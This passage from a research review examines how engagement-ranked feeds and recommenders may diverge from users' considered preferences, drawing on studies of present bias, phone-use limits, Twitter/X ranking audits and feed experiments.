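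In a simulation, researchers know the true rewards, so they can test whether an algorithm works when its assumptions hold and how badly it fails when one of them is changed. They can't learn from a simulation which biases real users have. Chan and colleagues explain that it is hard to test the algorithms on real people instead, because the experimenter would need to know what each person really wanted in order to score the algorithm. The experimenter could learn that only from the person's behaviour or reports, which may also be biased.

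### Newer models and the step to real users

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) directly examines whether recommendations make users better off. It defines regret as what a traveller lost by following a recommendation, whereas most research on recommenders measures what the platform lost by making a poor one. The two systems in *Recommender System as Slow and Fast Thinkers* (2026) are a quick and a slower calculation inside the recommender, and are unrelated to a user's impulses and goals despite the similar terminology.

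*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) models how a user's two systems choose from a list. With probability α, System 2 is active and the user takes the option they value most. Otherwise System 1 chooses at random, with more weight on some options than others. The paper proves that choice probabilities across different lists determine α, System 2's ranking and System 1's weights. It also shows that standard maximum likelihood methods can estimate all three, and applies the model to a platform that designs a list of products.

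An example with invented numbers shows how the method could work. Suppose α is 0.3, System 2 ranks a documentary first, a comedy second and celebrity gossip third, and System 1 chooses them in the ratio 1:3:6.

| List | Documentary | Comedy | Gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 37% | 21% | 42% |
| Comedy and gossip only | – | 53% | 47% |

Gossip is the most popular choice on the full list, so an algorithm that counted choices would rank it first. But removing the documentary raises the comedy's share from half of gossip's to slightly more than gossip's. Under softmax with fixed utilities, the ratio of the two shares would stay the same. The change shows that people who would have picked the documentary on purpose choose the comedy when the documentary is missing.

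A platform could vary its lists in this way without asking users any questions. The data would separate a perfectly consistent part of each person's choices from a random part, but, as with return visits, the interpretation comes from the model, which assumes that the consistent part is deliberate. If someone automatically opens the gossip every time it appears, and chooses among the other items more thoughtfully but less predictably, the model would label the automatic choices as deliberate and the thoughtful ones as not deliberate.

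## Experiments on what people choose for now and for later

Researchers who know what a person chose in advance have less need to make assumptions about whether the later choice was deliberate or impulsive. Suppose someone picks a documentary on Sunday for Thursday evening, but on Thursday watches celebrity gossip instead. The options are the same on both days but closer in time on Thursday. Psychologists and economists who have studied such differences for films, money and phone use have found that people's plans and behaviour often differ, but they disagree about how much of the difference is due to temptation.

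### Films for tonight and films for later

*Mixing virtue and vice* (Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman, 1999) reports two experiments with real choices. In one, people chose between highbrow and lowbrow films, and in the other, between instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. Some people chose one item at a time, while others chose all their items at once and so would have to wait for many of them. The researchers classed options with a small drawback now and a large benefit later as virtues, and options with a small benefit now and a large drawback later as vices. In both experiments, people who chose everything at once picked more virtues, as hyperbolic discounting predicts.

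The groups differed in more than delay, because one chose its films together and the other chose them one at a time. People who choose several things together tend to pick a mixture, which Read and colleagues also predicted and found. Someone who would watch a comedy on each of three nights might include a serious film in a set of three for variety. The experiment also compared different people, so it did not show any one person abandoning a plan.

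Whether a light film is a vice is also debatable. Farrell (2004), in *More on Netflix*, published an email from a reader, Hunt Stilwell, who described the experiment and gave *Schindler's List* as an example of a serious film and *The Mask* as an example of a light one. Stilwell saw little difference between the downsides of the two kinds for the viewer, apart perhaps from some wasted time. If he is right, choosing the comedy tonight is not much like indulging a vice such as smoking.

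Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, followed the same customers over time, but their study was observational. They used the records of 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian DVD rental company, who rented 101,545 discs between March and June 2006. Customers paid a flat monthly fee with no late fees and kept up to three discs at home. They chose films for the future by listing them in an online queue, and later decided which of the discs at home to watch first. The researchers did not know when people watched a film, so they used the date the disc was returned.

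Milkman and colleagues asked 145 American volunteers to rate films as "should" films, with long-term value, and as "want" films, with short-term appeal, then subtracted the second rating from the first. Characteristics such as genre and age explained 44 percent of the variation in this score among the 500 rated films that Quickflix also stocked. The researchers used those characteristics to estimate scores for all 17,258 films in the Quickflix catalogue.

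For each additional standard deviation in a film's score, the same customer kept it about 2 percent longer. That is about six hours, since customers kept discs for 12 days on average. The wartime documentary *Kokoda Frontline* had the highest score, and the action film *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest. The estimates imply that a customer would keep the documentary 17 percent longer than the action film, or about a day and a half.

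Milkman and colleagues also looked at 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other. Customers returned the pair in the opposite order 13.3 percent of the time if the more worthy film came first in the queue, and 11.3 percent if the lighter film did. Temptation can't explain the second figure, so a single reversal is poor evidence that a customer gave in to it. The researchers think that the gap between the two figures understates present bias, because in some pairs the second film must have arrived after the customer had finished with the first.

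People might also keep a documentary at home until they are in the mood for it. Milkman and colleagues argue against this explanation because customers who had rented more films were less inclined to keep worthy ones longer than light ones, and experience should not weaken a habit that served customers well. In a separate survey, 121 people explained why they had once returned such a pair out of order. About 65 percent said the lighter film was more appealing when the moment came, and 31 percent said they were saving the other for the right mood. Some reversals in rental records may also come from several people sharing an account rather than from one person changing their mind. One commenter on Farrell's post had let an eight-year-old daughter manage the family's queue.

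### Payments and limits on two thousand phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on phone use that ran from March to July 2020. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Participants installed an app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The analysis covers 1,933 people and focuses on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which the average participant used for a total of 153 minutes a day at the start. The paper's measure of social media use therefore includes ordinary web browsing.

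The researchers offered a quarter of the participants money to use these apps less. They paid $2.50 for each hour that people cut from their use over three weeks, up to $150. Participants learned three weeks beforehand whether they would get this offer.

| Three-week period | Change in daily use compared with people who were not offered the payment |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment | −5 minutes |
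| During the payment | −56 minutes (39 percent) |
| First period after the payment | −19 minutes |
| Second period after the payment | −12 minutes |

The reduction outlasted the payment, which is evidence of habit formation. People whose choices are time-consistent can form habits too, so this alone does not show a self-control problem. Participants correctly predicted that the reduction would last, but they did little to prepare in the three weeks before the payment, even though cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people know about habit formation but largely ignore it when they choose.

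To test self-control, the researchers let an independently selected 60 percent of participants set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the phone blocked the app. Some people could extend the limit immediately, others after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, and others not at all.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89 percent set some that were tighter than their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such limits in the last three weeks. Over 12 weeks, access to limits reduced use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent. Participants spent about 12 of those 22 minutes on other apps on their phones instead. Sticking to the limits would have cut total phone use by about 53 minutes a day, but many participants extended them.

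The researchers then measured how much people valued the limits by offering them a series of choices between keeping the limits for three more weeks and receiving various sums of money instead. A small random group received what they chose, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits.

In three of the surveys, participants also predicted their future use, with a small reward for accuracy. The researchers first told them how much they had used the apps in the previous three weeks. People with neither the payment nor the limits still underestimated their use over the next three weeks by an average of 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 percent.

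### What a usage log leaves out

Demand for limits and mistaken forecasts reveal something that a log of phone use does not contain. Imagine four people who each use a video app for 100 minutes tonight:

| Person | Minutes wanted, as of yesterday | Minutes predicted yesterday | Minutes used tonight | Would pay for a 60-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 100 | 100 | 100 | No |
| Naive | 60 | 60 | 100 | No |
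| Sophisticated | 60 | 100 | 100 | Yes |
| Partly naive | 60 | 90 | 100 | Yes |

The log contains only the 100 minutes, which are the same for everyone. Recording more such evenings would not separate these people.

The three who wanted 60 minutes all went 40 minutes over. The sophisticated person expected this and would pay for a limit, a commitment device that makes the later choice match the earlier one. The content person would not pay, because a limit could only keep them from doing what they wanted. The naive person would not pay either, because they expected to stop after an hour, a forecast that was 40 minutes too low. The partly naive person foresaw 30 of the 40 extra minutes. Researchers can therefore use demand for limits to infer how much of the problem people foresee, and forecast errors to infer how much they miss.

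One wrong forecast proves little, because something unexpected may have happened that evening. But if people forecast well, such events should increase use about as often as they reduce it, so the errors should roughly cancel out across many people. In the experiment, people underestimated their use in every survey, even though average use was fairly steady.

A platform could ask people how much they want to use an app. When Allcott and colleagues also asked people about their phone use, 42 percent said they used their phones the right amount, and those who said they used them too much wanted to cut down by 34 percent on average. Such answers are weaker evidence of what people want than giving up money for a limit or leaving one switched on for weeks, because people can say they want to use their phones less without giving anything up.

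### How 24 minutes becomes 31 percent

Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to estimate how much social media use comes from self-control problems. In the model, people deciding in advance weigh the benefits of using the apps against other uses of their time. When the moment comes, they also feel a pull, γ, worth a certain number of dollars per hour. In simplified notation, daily use in hours is

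use = (a + h × s + γ − p)/b

Here a is the basic appeal of the apps, s is the accumulated effect of past use, h is the strength of that effect and p is the price of an hour's use. The number b is the price per hour that would reduce daily use by one hour.

The experiment supplies each number in turn:

1. The payment acted like a price of 2.50 dollars an hour and reduced use by 56 minutes, or 0.93 hours. So b is 2.50/0.93, or about 2.68.
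2. In their first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes, or 0.405 hours. If they removed the whole pull, then γ is 0.405 × 2.68, or about 1.09 dollars an hour.
3. People underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes. Multiplying this by b in the same way gives about 0.27 dollars an hour, so they failed to foresee about a quarter of the pull.
4. The reductions that remained after the payment ended show how fast habits fade. They imply that using the apps for one more minute every day eventually creates a habit worth another 0.49 minutes. Those minutes strengthen the habit in turn, so the total effect is 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or about 1.96 minutes.
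5. In the long run, the pull therefore accounts for 24.3 × 1.96, or about 48 minutes a day, which is 31 percent of the original 153 minutes.

About half of the 48 minutes comes from the measured effect of the limits, and the other half from the model of habits. If that model were right, the limits should have become more effective as old habits faded. Instead, their effect declined slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. Allcott and colleagues point out this tension and suggest that people may have lost motivation, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. Without the model of habits, only the observed 16 percent reduction would remain.

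But the estimate assumes that limits remove the whole pull, and many people extended their limits, presumably in some cases because they were tempted. If limits removed only half the pull, the true γ would be twice as large. Alternative methods gave values between about 1 and 3 dollars an hour, and most implied a larger effect on use than 31 percent.

A pull that accounts for much of people's use may still do modest harm, because the extra minutes are often nearly as good as the alternative. In a version of the model without habits, the loss rises steadily from zero on the first extra minute to 1.09 dollars an hour on the last, so the average is half of 1.09. Over 0.405 extra hours a day, this comes to 22 cents a day, or 4.62 dollars over three weeks, close to the 4.20 dollars that people gave up to keep the limits.

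In *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems, but they emphasise how much this varies between people. They estimate that these problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. Scaled up to all American users, the loss is about 20 billion dollars a year. They compare this with estimates that individual platforms provide benefits worth 50 billion to over 300 billion dollars a year in the United States, and say that people can overuse a product and still gain a lot from it.

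The brief also separates addictive features from engaging ones. Both make people spend longer on an app, but people choosing in advance would want to restrict the addictive ones and keep the others. In their model, Kleinberg and colleagues similarly distinguish moreish content from content that people keep wanting. Allcott and colleagues call for more research on how to tell addictive features from engaging ones. They note that short videos have become far more popular since 2020 and that their data do not cover anyone under 18.

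### Who took part, and what the surveys encouraged

The advertisements reached about 3.3 million people, of whom 0.8 percent clicked. The advertisements did not mention phone use, so they should not have attracted mainly people who were worried about it. But those who clicked had to agree to install an app that tracked their phone use, and many did not. The final participants were younger, more educated and more often female than American adults in general. Adjusting for such differences raised the estimated effect of self-control problems, but it can't correct for other differences between people who join a study like this and people who don't. The researchers also excluded the 5 percent or so who already used an app to limit their phone use, some of whom probably had the greatest demand for limits.

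Participants may also have tried to do what they thought the researchers wanted. The surveys asked people about their ideal use, led them through setting limits to match it and encouraged them to turn the limits on. Carrera and colleagues found that people sometimes accept commitment contracts because of this kind of pressure or because they make mistakes. Allcott and colleagues reply that this earlier work studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants kept limits on their phones for weeks. People who used tighter limits also tended to report more signs of addiction.

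This makes it unlikely that pressure explains all of the demand, though it could explain some. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues say limits would probably have had a smaller effect without the guided setup.

Pressure is a greater concern for what people later reported about themselves. Both the payment and the limits reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep because of the phone. Overall well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations with the payment and 0.04 with the limits, but the second increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

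A smaller experiment by Hoong, which Allcott and colleagues describe as an important forerunner, also supports the main findings. Hoong encouraged people to use self-control tools, compared their predicted and ideal use with their actual use, and found signs of substantial self-control problems.

### Reversals without temptation

Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that someone can reverse a choice without being tempted. They imagine people who are perfectly patient but find it harder to judge how good something will be when it is further away.

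Such a person has a general idea of how good things of this kind usually are, μ, and forms an impression, s, of the particular thing on offer. The impression is right on average but contains random error. The sensible estimate is a compromise:

estimate = μ + D(t) × (s − μ)

The more uncertain the person's impression is, the more they rely on their general idea of things of this kind. If the variance of the impression's error grows in proportion to the delay t, the weight on the impression is D(t) = 1/(1 + αt), where α is the ratio of the error variance at a delay of one period to the true variance among things of this kind. This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, although the person does not discount the future.

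Suppose μ = 0 and α = 1, and a person can choose a reward with a true value of 100 today or 110 tomorrow. They see today's reward clearly but on average estimate tomorrow's at 55, so they typically take the 100. If both rewards are a month further away, the later one looks better on average, as it did to the hyperbolic discounter choosing between 100 and 110 dollars. But this person would always wait if they could see both rewards clearly.

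Gabaix and Laibson predict that people with poor foresight discount less when they have more time to think or more experience with the kind of choice. Information would therefore help them more than a time limit would. The prediction also weakens the DVD study's argument that improvement with experience is evidence of present bias, because customers with poor foresight would also improve as they learned what they feel like watching after work.

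Poor foresight is a less convincing explanation of the phone experiment. The people in Gabaix and Laibson's model don't lack self-control, so they have no wish to restrict their later choices and would not give up $4.20 to have their phone block Facebook. Demand for limits is therefore better evidence of temptation than a reversal is. The forecast errors are more ambiguous, since people might underestimate their use simply because they are bad at forecasting. Poor foresight and present bias can also exist together, and Gabaix and Laibson do not claim that their explanation replaces present bias.

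The randomly assigned waiting times for extending a limit may provide more evidence. Allcott and colleagues say in their 2026 brief that they are analysing these waiting times with Peter Maxted and Carl Meyer. If temptation fades within minutes, even a two-minute wait should bring people's decisions closer to their plans. But a wait also gives people time to think, so fewer extensions alone would not prove that temptation was the cause.

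Difficult calculations can also make choices look hyperbolic. *Complexity and Hyperbolic Discounting* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2023) compared ordinary choices about delayed money with puzzles that involved no delay. In one puzzle, people had to say what 50 dollars would be worth after shrinking by 4 percent twelve times, with the result paid immediately. The right answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about 30.60 dollars. People tended to undervalue the money when it shrank once or twice and overvalue it when it shrank many times.

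Researchers usually attribute this pattern to hyperbolic discounting. Fitting the beta-delta formula to these answers gave a β of 0.85, although nobody had to wait for anything. In the ordinary money choices, people who were less sure of their answers, or gave different answers to the same question, also seemed to discount more hyperbolically. Enke and colleagues attribute about 85 percent of the decline in impatience over longer delays to errors of this kind.

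They found no such explanation for reversals. When they moved both payments further into the future by the same amount, people became more willing to wait for the later one. This effect was sizeable and unrelated to how uncertain people were. It did not grow when the researchers made the calculations harder, and did not appear in the puzzles without delays. So the shape of someone's discounting over many delays is poor evidence of present bias, but a change in their choice when both options come closer is better evidence. An algorithm that estimated β from the shape alone could wrongly classify a confused user as impulsive. But these experiments used money and explicit calculations, and such confusion may matter less when someone is choosing a film.

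### Quick choices and the algorithms trained on them

Feeds learn largely from choices that people make with little thought, and there is evidence that people's snap decisions tend to be more prejudiced than their slower ones. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan, Davenport, Ludwig and Mullainathan found that algorithms trained on more automatic choices were more biased than those trained on more deliberate ones.

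The experiment studied prejudice, not whether people had abandoned a plan. Training a feed on slower choices might therefore make it less prejudiced without serving people's long-term goals any better. Someone can spend ten minutes choosing a film and still pick one they had planned to avoid.

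## Comparisons of engagement-ranked feeds with what users say they want

Researchers rarely know what users of a working feed had planned to see. But they can ask users to rate individual posts, and check whether a ranking designed to maximise engagement favours the posts they say they want. Such studies often find a mismatch. Temptation is one possible cause, but most of the studies can't distinguish it from several others.

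### Twitter's ranking against a chronological timeline

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's ranking in February 2023. They registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 806 American users. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets in Twitter's ranked feed, covering the screen so that the user didn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. This chronological timeline was the baseline, since someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets under almost any ranking.

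Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. They rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy each author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they said whether its author was expressing hostility towards the opposing side, and how the tweet affected their own view of each side. Finally, they answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter.

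The table shows how Twitter's ranking differed from the chronological timeline, in standard deviations:

| | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | – |
| Hostility to the opposing side | +0.24 | – |
| Reader's view of their political opponents | −0.17 | – |
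| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The standard deviation here measures how much users' averages varied on the chronological timeline. If those averages followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would move a typical timeline from the 50th percentile for anger to about the 68th.

People wanted the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected less than the political tweets in the chronological timeline. But across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranked selection, so the ranking presumably did better on nonpolitical tweets. Both differences are small compared with the difference in anger.

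Twitter's ranking led readers to report feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected more happiness and less of the other three emotions, because a company that wants people to return has a reason to please them. The results for the tweets' content were similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the readers, judged it.

Part of the 0.24 figure for hostility may reflect a larger share of political tweets rather than more hostile ones, because the researchers counted every non-political tweet as free of hostility. But according to the 2023 preprint by Milli and colleagues, an average of 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both timelines, which makes every difference look smaller. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

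The audit compares people's ratings with the tweets Twitter chose to show them, not with the tweets they clicked on. The evidence that ranking increases engagement comes from Twitter's internal experiments, in which the ranked timeline increased the time people spent on the platform. So if someone didn't want a tweet, it may be one they would have found hard to resist, or Twitter may have wrongly predicted that they would engage with it.

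### Ranking the same tweets by their ratings

Milli and colleagues also simulated a timeline based on stated preferences by keeping the ten highest-rated of the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, breaking ties at random. This timeline was bound to score well on stated preference, so the results for emotion and politics are more informative. The simulated timeline contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile content than Twitter's ranking did.

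But the new timeline was also more one-sided. Nearly all of the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side also became less common, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. It did not differ significantly from Twitter's timeline in how it affected people's views of either side.

Agan and colleagues' study of automatic choices had found the opposite for race and religion on Facebook, where ranking by stated preferences reduced people's exposure to their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly on purpose. If so, asking them to reflect would not remove this preference.

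The researchers tried a version that broke ties between equally rated tweets by choosing those without hostility instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side than the other timelines did. However, the tie-breaking rule reflects the researchers' view of what is good for public debate, and participants had not asked for it.

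These results come from a pool of only about twenty tweets per person, around half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could choose from far more, including polite tweets from the other side that people might welcome. Nobody used the new timeline, so the simulation also can't show whether people would have used it more or less.

### X's ranking since the audit

In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies and spending at least two minutes on a tweet. The code that X published in January 2026 still scores posts by predicted engagement, but it works differently inside, so the audit's exact figures may not apply to it.

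Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) provide later evidence, from September and October 2024, in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked 715 American users about their personal values, using a standard list of 19 that includes tradition, caring and protecting nature. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts from accounts each user followed, and measured which values made a post more likely to reach the user's main feed.

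They then calculated how well two orderings of the values matched, on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). People's own values partly matched those in posts from the accounts they followed (an average of 0.30) but were slightly opposed to those the ranking promoted (an average of −0.15). The mismatch with the ranking was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the Republican figure was slightly positive.

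People's own behaviour offers a possible explanation. The posts they liked and reposted generally fitted their values, but the posts they replied to did not:

| Match with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If people reply to posts to argue with them, such a ranking would show them more posts they disagree with. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs a causal test. Their data on personal engagement cover only 961 actions by 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 percent of engagement.

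Someone's general values are also only an indirect guide to what they want to read. A person who cares a lot about nature may prefer to read about football on X.

### Young adults as feed designers

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked young Americans to do the ranking themselves. The researchers surveyed social media users aged 18 to 24 in October and December 2024 and interviewed 20 of them.

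In the survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react by instinct. They then saw eight other posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but did not engage significantly more with posts from high-quality sources.

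Kim and colleagues counted someone as having a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post but gave that type of post at most one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 met this definition, and only they were eligible for an interview. The definition is broad. Someone who reacted to all eight posts and spread their ten coins as evenly as possible would count as having a gap, because an equal share is only 1.25 coins per post.

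In the interviews, each participant chose one of three imaginary users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Participants described the values that should guide this person's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 posts. Afterwards, the researchers showed them the same posts ranked by their engagement on Facebook.

The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than random orderings did. The participants' feeds also put more trustworthy sources near the top, and participants were generally more satisfied with them. Four participants made feeds that looked more like the engagement feed. Two of them had deliberately thought like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two had wanted an educational feed but did not know which sources were reliable.

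Unlike Milli and colleagues' simulated timeline, these feeds were about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. One participant put Fox News next to CNN so that the reader would see more than one kind of content. But the researchers had supplied a balanced set of posts, and people may value balance more when they choose for someone else.

Participants mostly attributed the gap to the platforms. They said that controversy attracts reactions, that platforms make money from those reactions, and that people with strong opinions react most and so have the most influence on the ranking. One participant had liked a conspiracy post and was then shown many similar ones. None of these explanations requires a failure of self-control. That participant may have been happy to see the first post but not wanted more like it.

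Kim and colleagues used imaginary users partly so that participants would feel less pressure to give respectable answers about themselves. But this meant participants were asked what somebody else ought to see rather than what they themselves wanted. Because the study was small and excluded people without a gap, it is better evidence of how young people reason about what makes a feed good than of how common the gap is. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, while real platforms personalise theirs.

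### Hiding toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. In the summer of 2022, 742 people installed a browser extension that recorded their use of the three platforms. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text from about half of them, and it did so for six weeks. It hid a post or comment if an algorithm predicted that more than three in ten people would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. This removed about 7 percent of the content and reduced the average toxicity score by 73 percent.

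People engaged less as a result. They spent 1.3 fewer minutes a day on Facebook, a drop of 9 percent, and saw 27 percent fewer advertisements there. Daily time on YouTube fell by 0.6 minutes, while time on Twitter did not change significantly. Time on other social sites, where the extension hid nothing, rose by 1.8 minutes a day, about as much as people had cut from Facebook and YouTube.

Under revealed preference, these results would mean that hiding toxic posts made the platforms worse for their users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues tested this by asking people about their well-being and how much another month of the extension was worth to them, and found no significant effect on either. They warn that this null result is not definitive, partly because they could match only 384 participants to survey answers. The advertisements and installation pages had not mentioned toxicity, and there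 was little sign that posts had been hidden, so some people may not have known what the extension did when they valued it.

A separate experiment with 4,120 people tested whether engagement is a sign of enjoyment. Participants practised for a job copying out social media posts. Some copied a toxic post and others a milder version of it. In one pair, the toxic post expressed hatred of a racial group and the milder version expressed hatred of Mondays. Participants could click to read the comments, but this took time and earned them nothing. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for copying 100 posts.

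| | Hateful post, compared with its milder version | Profane post, compared with its milder version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the share who opened the comments | +9.4 percentage points | +2.8 points (not significant) |
| Change in the payment people asked for | +$0.62 | +$0.03 (not significant) |
| Entertainment rating out of 100 | 24, compared with 35 | 39, compared with 34 |

People who saw the hateful post asked for slightly more money to read more posts like it, although this difference was no longer significant in some of the checks. If they had opened the comments because they enjoyed such posts, they should have asked for less. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxic posts arouse curiosity, and that engagement and welfare do not necessarily move together. Their abstract, revised in May 2026, keeps the finding about curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

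The experiment is good evidence that people will click on something they find unpleasant. It is weaker evidence about the value of a feed, because the payment measures how people feel about a tedious copying job. Someone who scrolls past a hateful post in a second might hardly mind it.

### Measuring use and experience for six months

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment without the platforms' help. They used a browser extension to change the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of American adults from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants saw either the usual ranking or one of five alternatives intended to be better for society. For example, one alternative moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up and toxic posts down, and another added news from reliable sources.

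On average, the alternatives reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties. But people reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations, and the alternatives had no detectable effect on well-being.

People reported the worst experiences with the feeds that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and contrary opinions can be unpleasant, and that these feeds may have pushed out posts people valued. The feed that ranked toxic posts lower did not significantly worsen people's experiences. The average covers all five alternative feeds, so it doesn't show that the people who spent longer on X were the ones who enjoyed it less.

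None of the five feeds used what each person had asked for, so the result is not evidence against ranking by stated preferences. It shows that reducing the role of engagement may not please users, even when the replacement is designed for a worthy purpose. It also suggests that X's ranking did not maximize the time users spent on the platform, since posts chosen for other reasons kept them there slightly longer.

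Kalra (2025) tested a feed of randomly chosen posts in an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian platform similar to TikTok. The random feed reduced exposure to toxic content by 27 percent, but also total use by 35 percent. Random selection removes posts that people would be glad to see along with posts they would regret seeing, so the fall in use is weak evidence of how much of the original viewing was impulsive.

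Stray and colleagues also describe a 2026 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues that switched X users between the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Switching had mixed effects on engagement and political opinions, and no effect on hostility between the parties. People in Milli and colleagues' audit felt worse about their political opponents immediately after reading the tweets Twitter picked, but those reactions may not last.

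### Why clicks and ratings can differ

None of these studies compared people's choices in advance with their choices in the moment, so none observed time inconsistency directly. Even the ratings in the Twitter audit could reflect present bias, since people gave them just after reading each tweet. The estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of social media use is based on different evidence, from time limits and forecasts.

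Suppose someone opens an angry political post, reads the comments, and then answers that they don't want to see posts like it. Any of these reasons could explain it, and each suggests a different test:

| Possible reason | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Present bias | The person leaves such posts out of next week's feed but adds them back when the time comes, or chooses a filter that they can't switch off immediately |
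| Curiosity | The person opens fewer such posts when a summary of the comments appears next to them |
| Wanting to give a respectable answer | The person says "yes" more often when the answer is anonymous or will determine what they see |
| Concern for others | The person rejects such posts for a feed that everyone sees but keeps them in their own |
| One was enough | The person wants the first such post of the day but not the fifth |

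Curiosity and present bias can overlap, as when someone resolves not to read the comments and then becomes too curious to resist. A summary would reduce their clicks, as it would for a curious person who had never resolved to stay away, so only a choice made in advance would show that they had broken a resolution. But curiosity often involves no conflict. A person may just want to know what the fuss is about and be satisfied once they do.

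Social desirability, the wish to give answers that others will approve of, is a particular concern when an answer has no consequences. Nobody in the coin task received the feed they had chosen with their coins. If people knew that their coins would determine next week's feed, someone who enjoys celebrity gossip would have a reason to admit it.

Concern for others can affect both what users say they want and what they engage with. A participant who ranks fact-checks first may be thinking about what is good for society rather than what they would enjoy. Someone who replies to a false claim may be deliberately trying to correct it, and their wish to see fewer false claims is deliberate too. In that case, a feed would be wrong to treat the reply as a request for more such claims, and a model would be wrong to attribute the reply to System 1.

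The last reason in the table is that clicks and survey answers can concern different things. A click concerns a single post, while the question in the Twitter audit was about "tweets like" it. Someone can consistently want to read one article about a scandal but not ten.

Even an honest rating may not express a considered goal. Participants in the audit judged about twenty tweets in a survey that took around half an hour, and some may have grown tired. Of the 806 participants, 447 took part more than once, but the researchers collected new timelines each time, so the results don't show whether people would have rated the same tweet the same way a week later. Asking about some of the same tweets again would have helped separate stable wishes from passing moods.

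One experiment could test several of these explanations together. On Sunday, people would privately choose the mix of posts for their own feed on Thursday evening, knowing that the choice would take effect. On Thursday, a randomly selected half could revise it. Since both choices would be private and have real consequences, a wish to look respectable could not easily explain a difference between them. Some people would change their minds for ordinary reasons, such as big news, so the researchers would need to compare changes in both directions, as Milkman and colleagues did with DVDs. If people added angry posts on Thursday much more often than they removed them, across many weeks, that would be good evidence of present bias.

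## Trials of feeds that ask users for their considered preferences

A feed could follow people's Sunday choices only if it had a way of asking for them. Platforms and researchers have tried several, and each reaches the ranking by a different route:

| Method | What the user does | How the answer changes the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Survey after viewing | Rates a single video | A model learns to predict the rating for every user and video, and the prediction raises or lowers a video's score |
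| Control | Presses "not interested", mutes a word or picks topics | The platform hides matching posts or changes their weight |
| Written instruction | Describes the feed they want | A language model turns the description into filters and weights, or scores each post against it |
| Prompt while scrolling | Confirms or corrects a guess about what they want | The system revises a written preference, then adds or removes videos to match |

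All four collect stated preferences. Whether these are also reflective preferences depends on when the system asks and what it asks about.

### From a few answers to a score for every video

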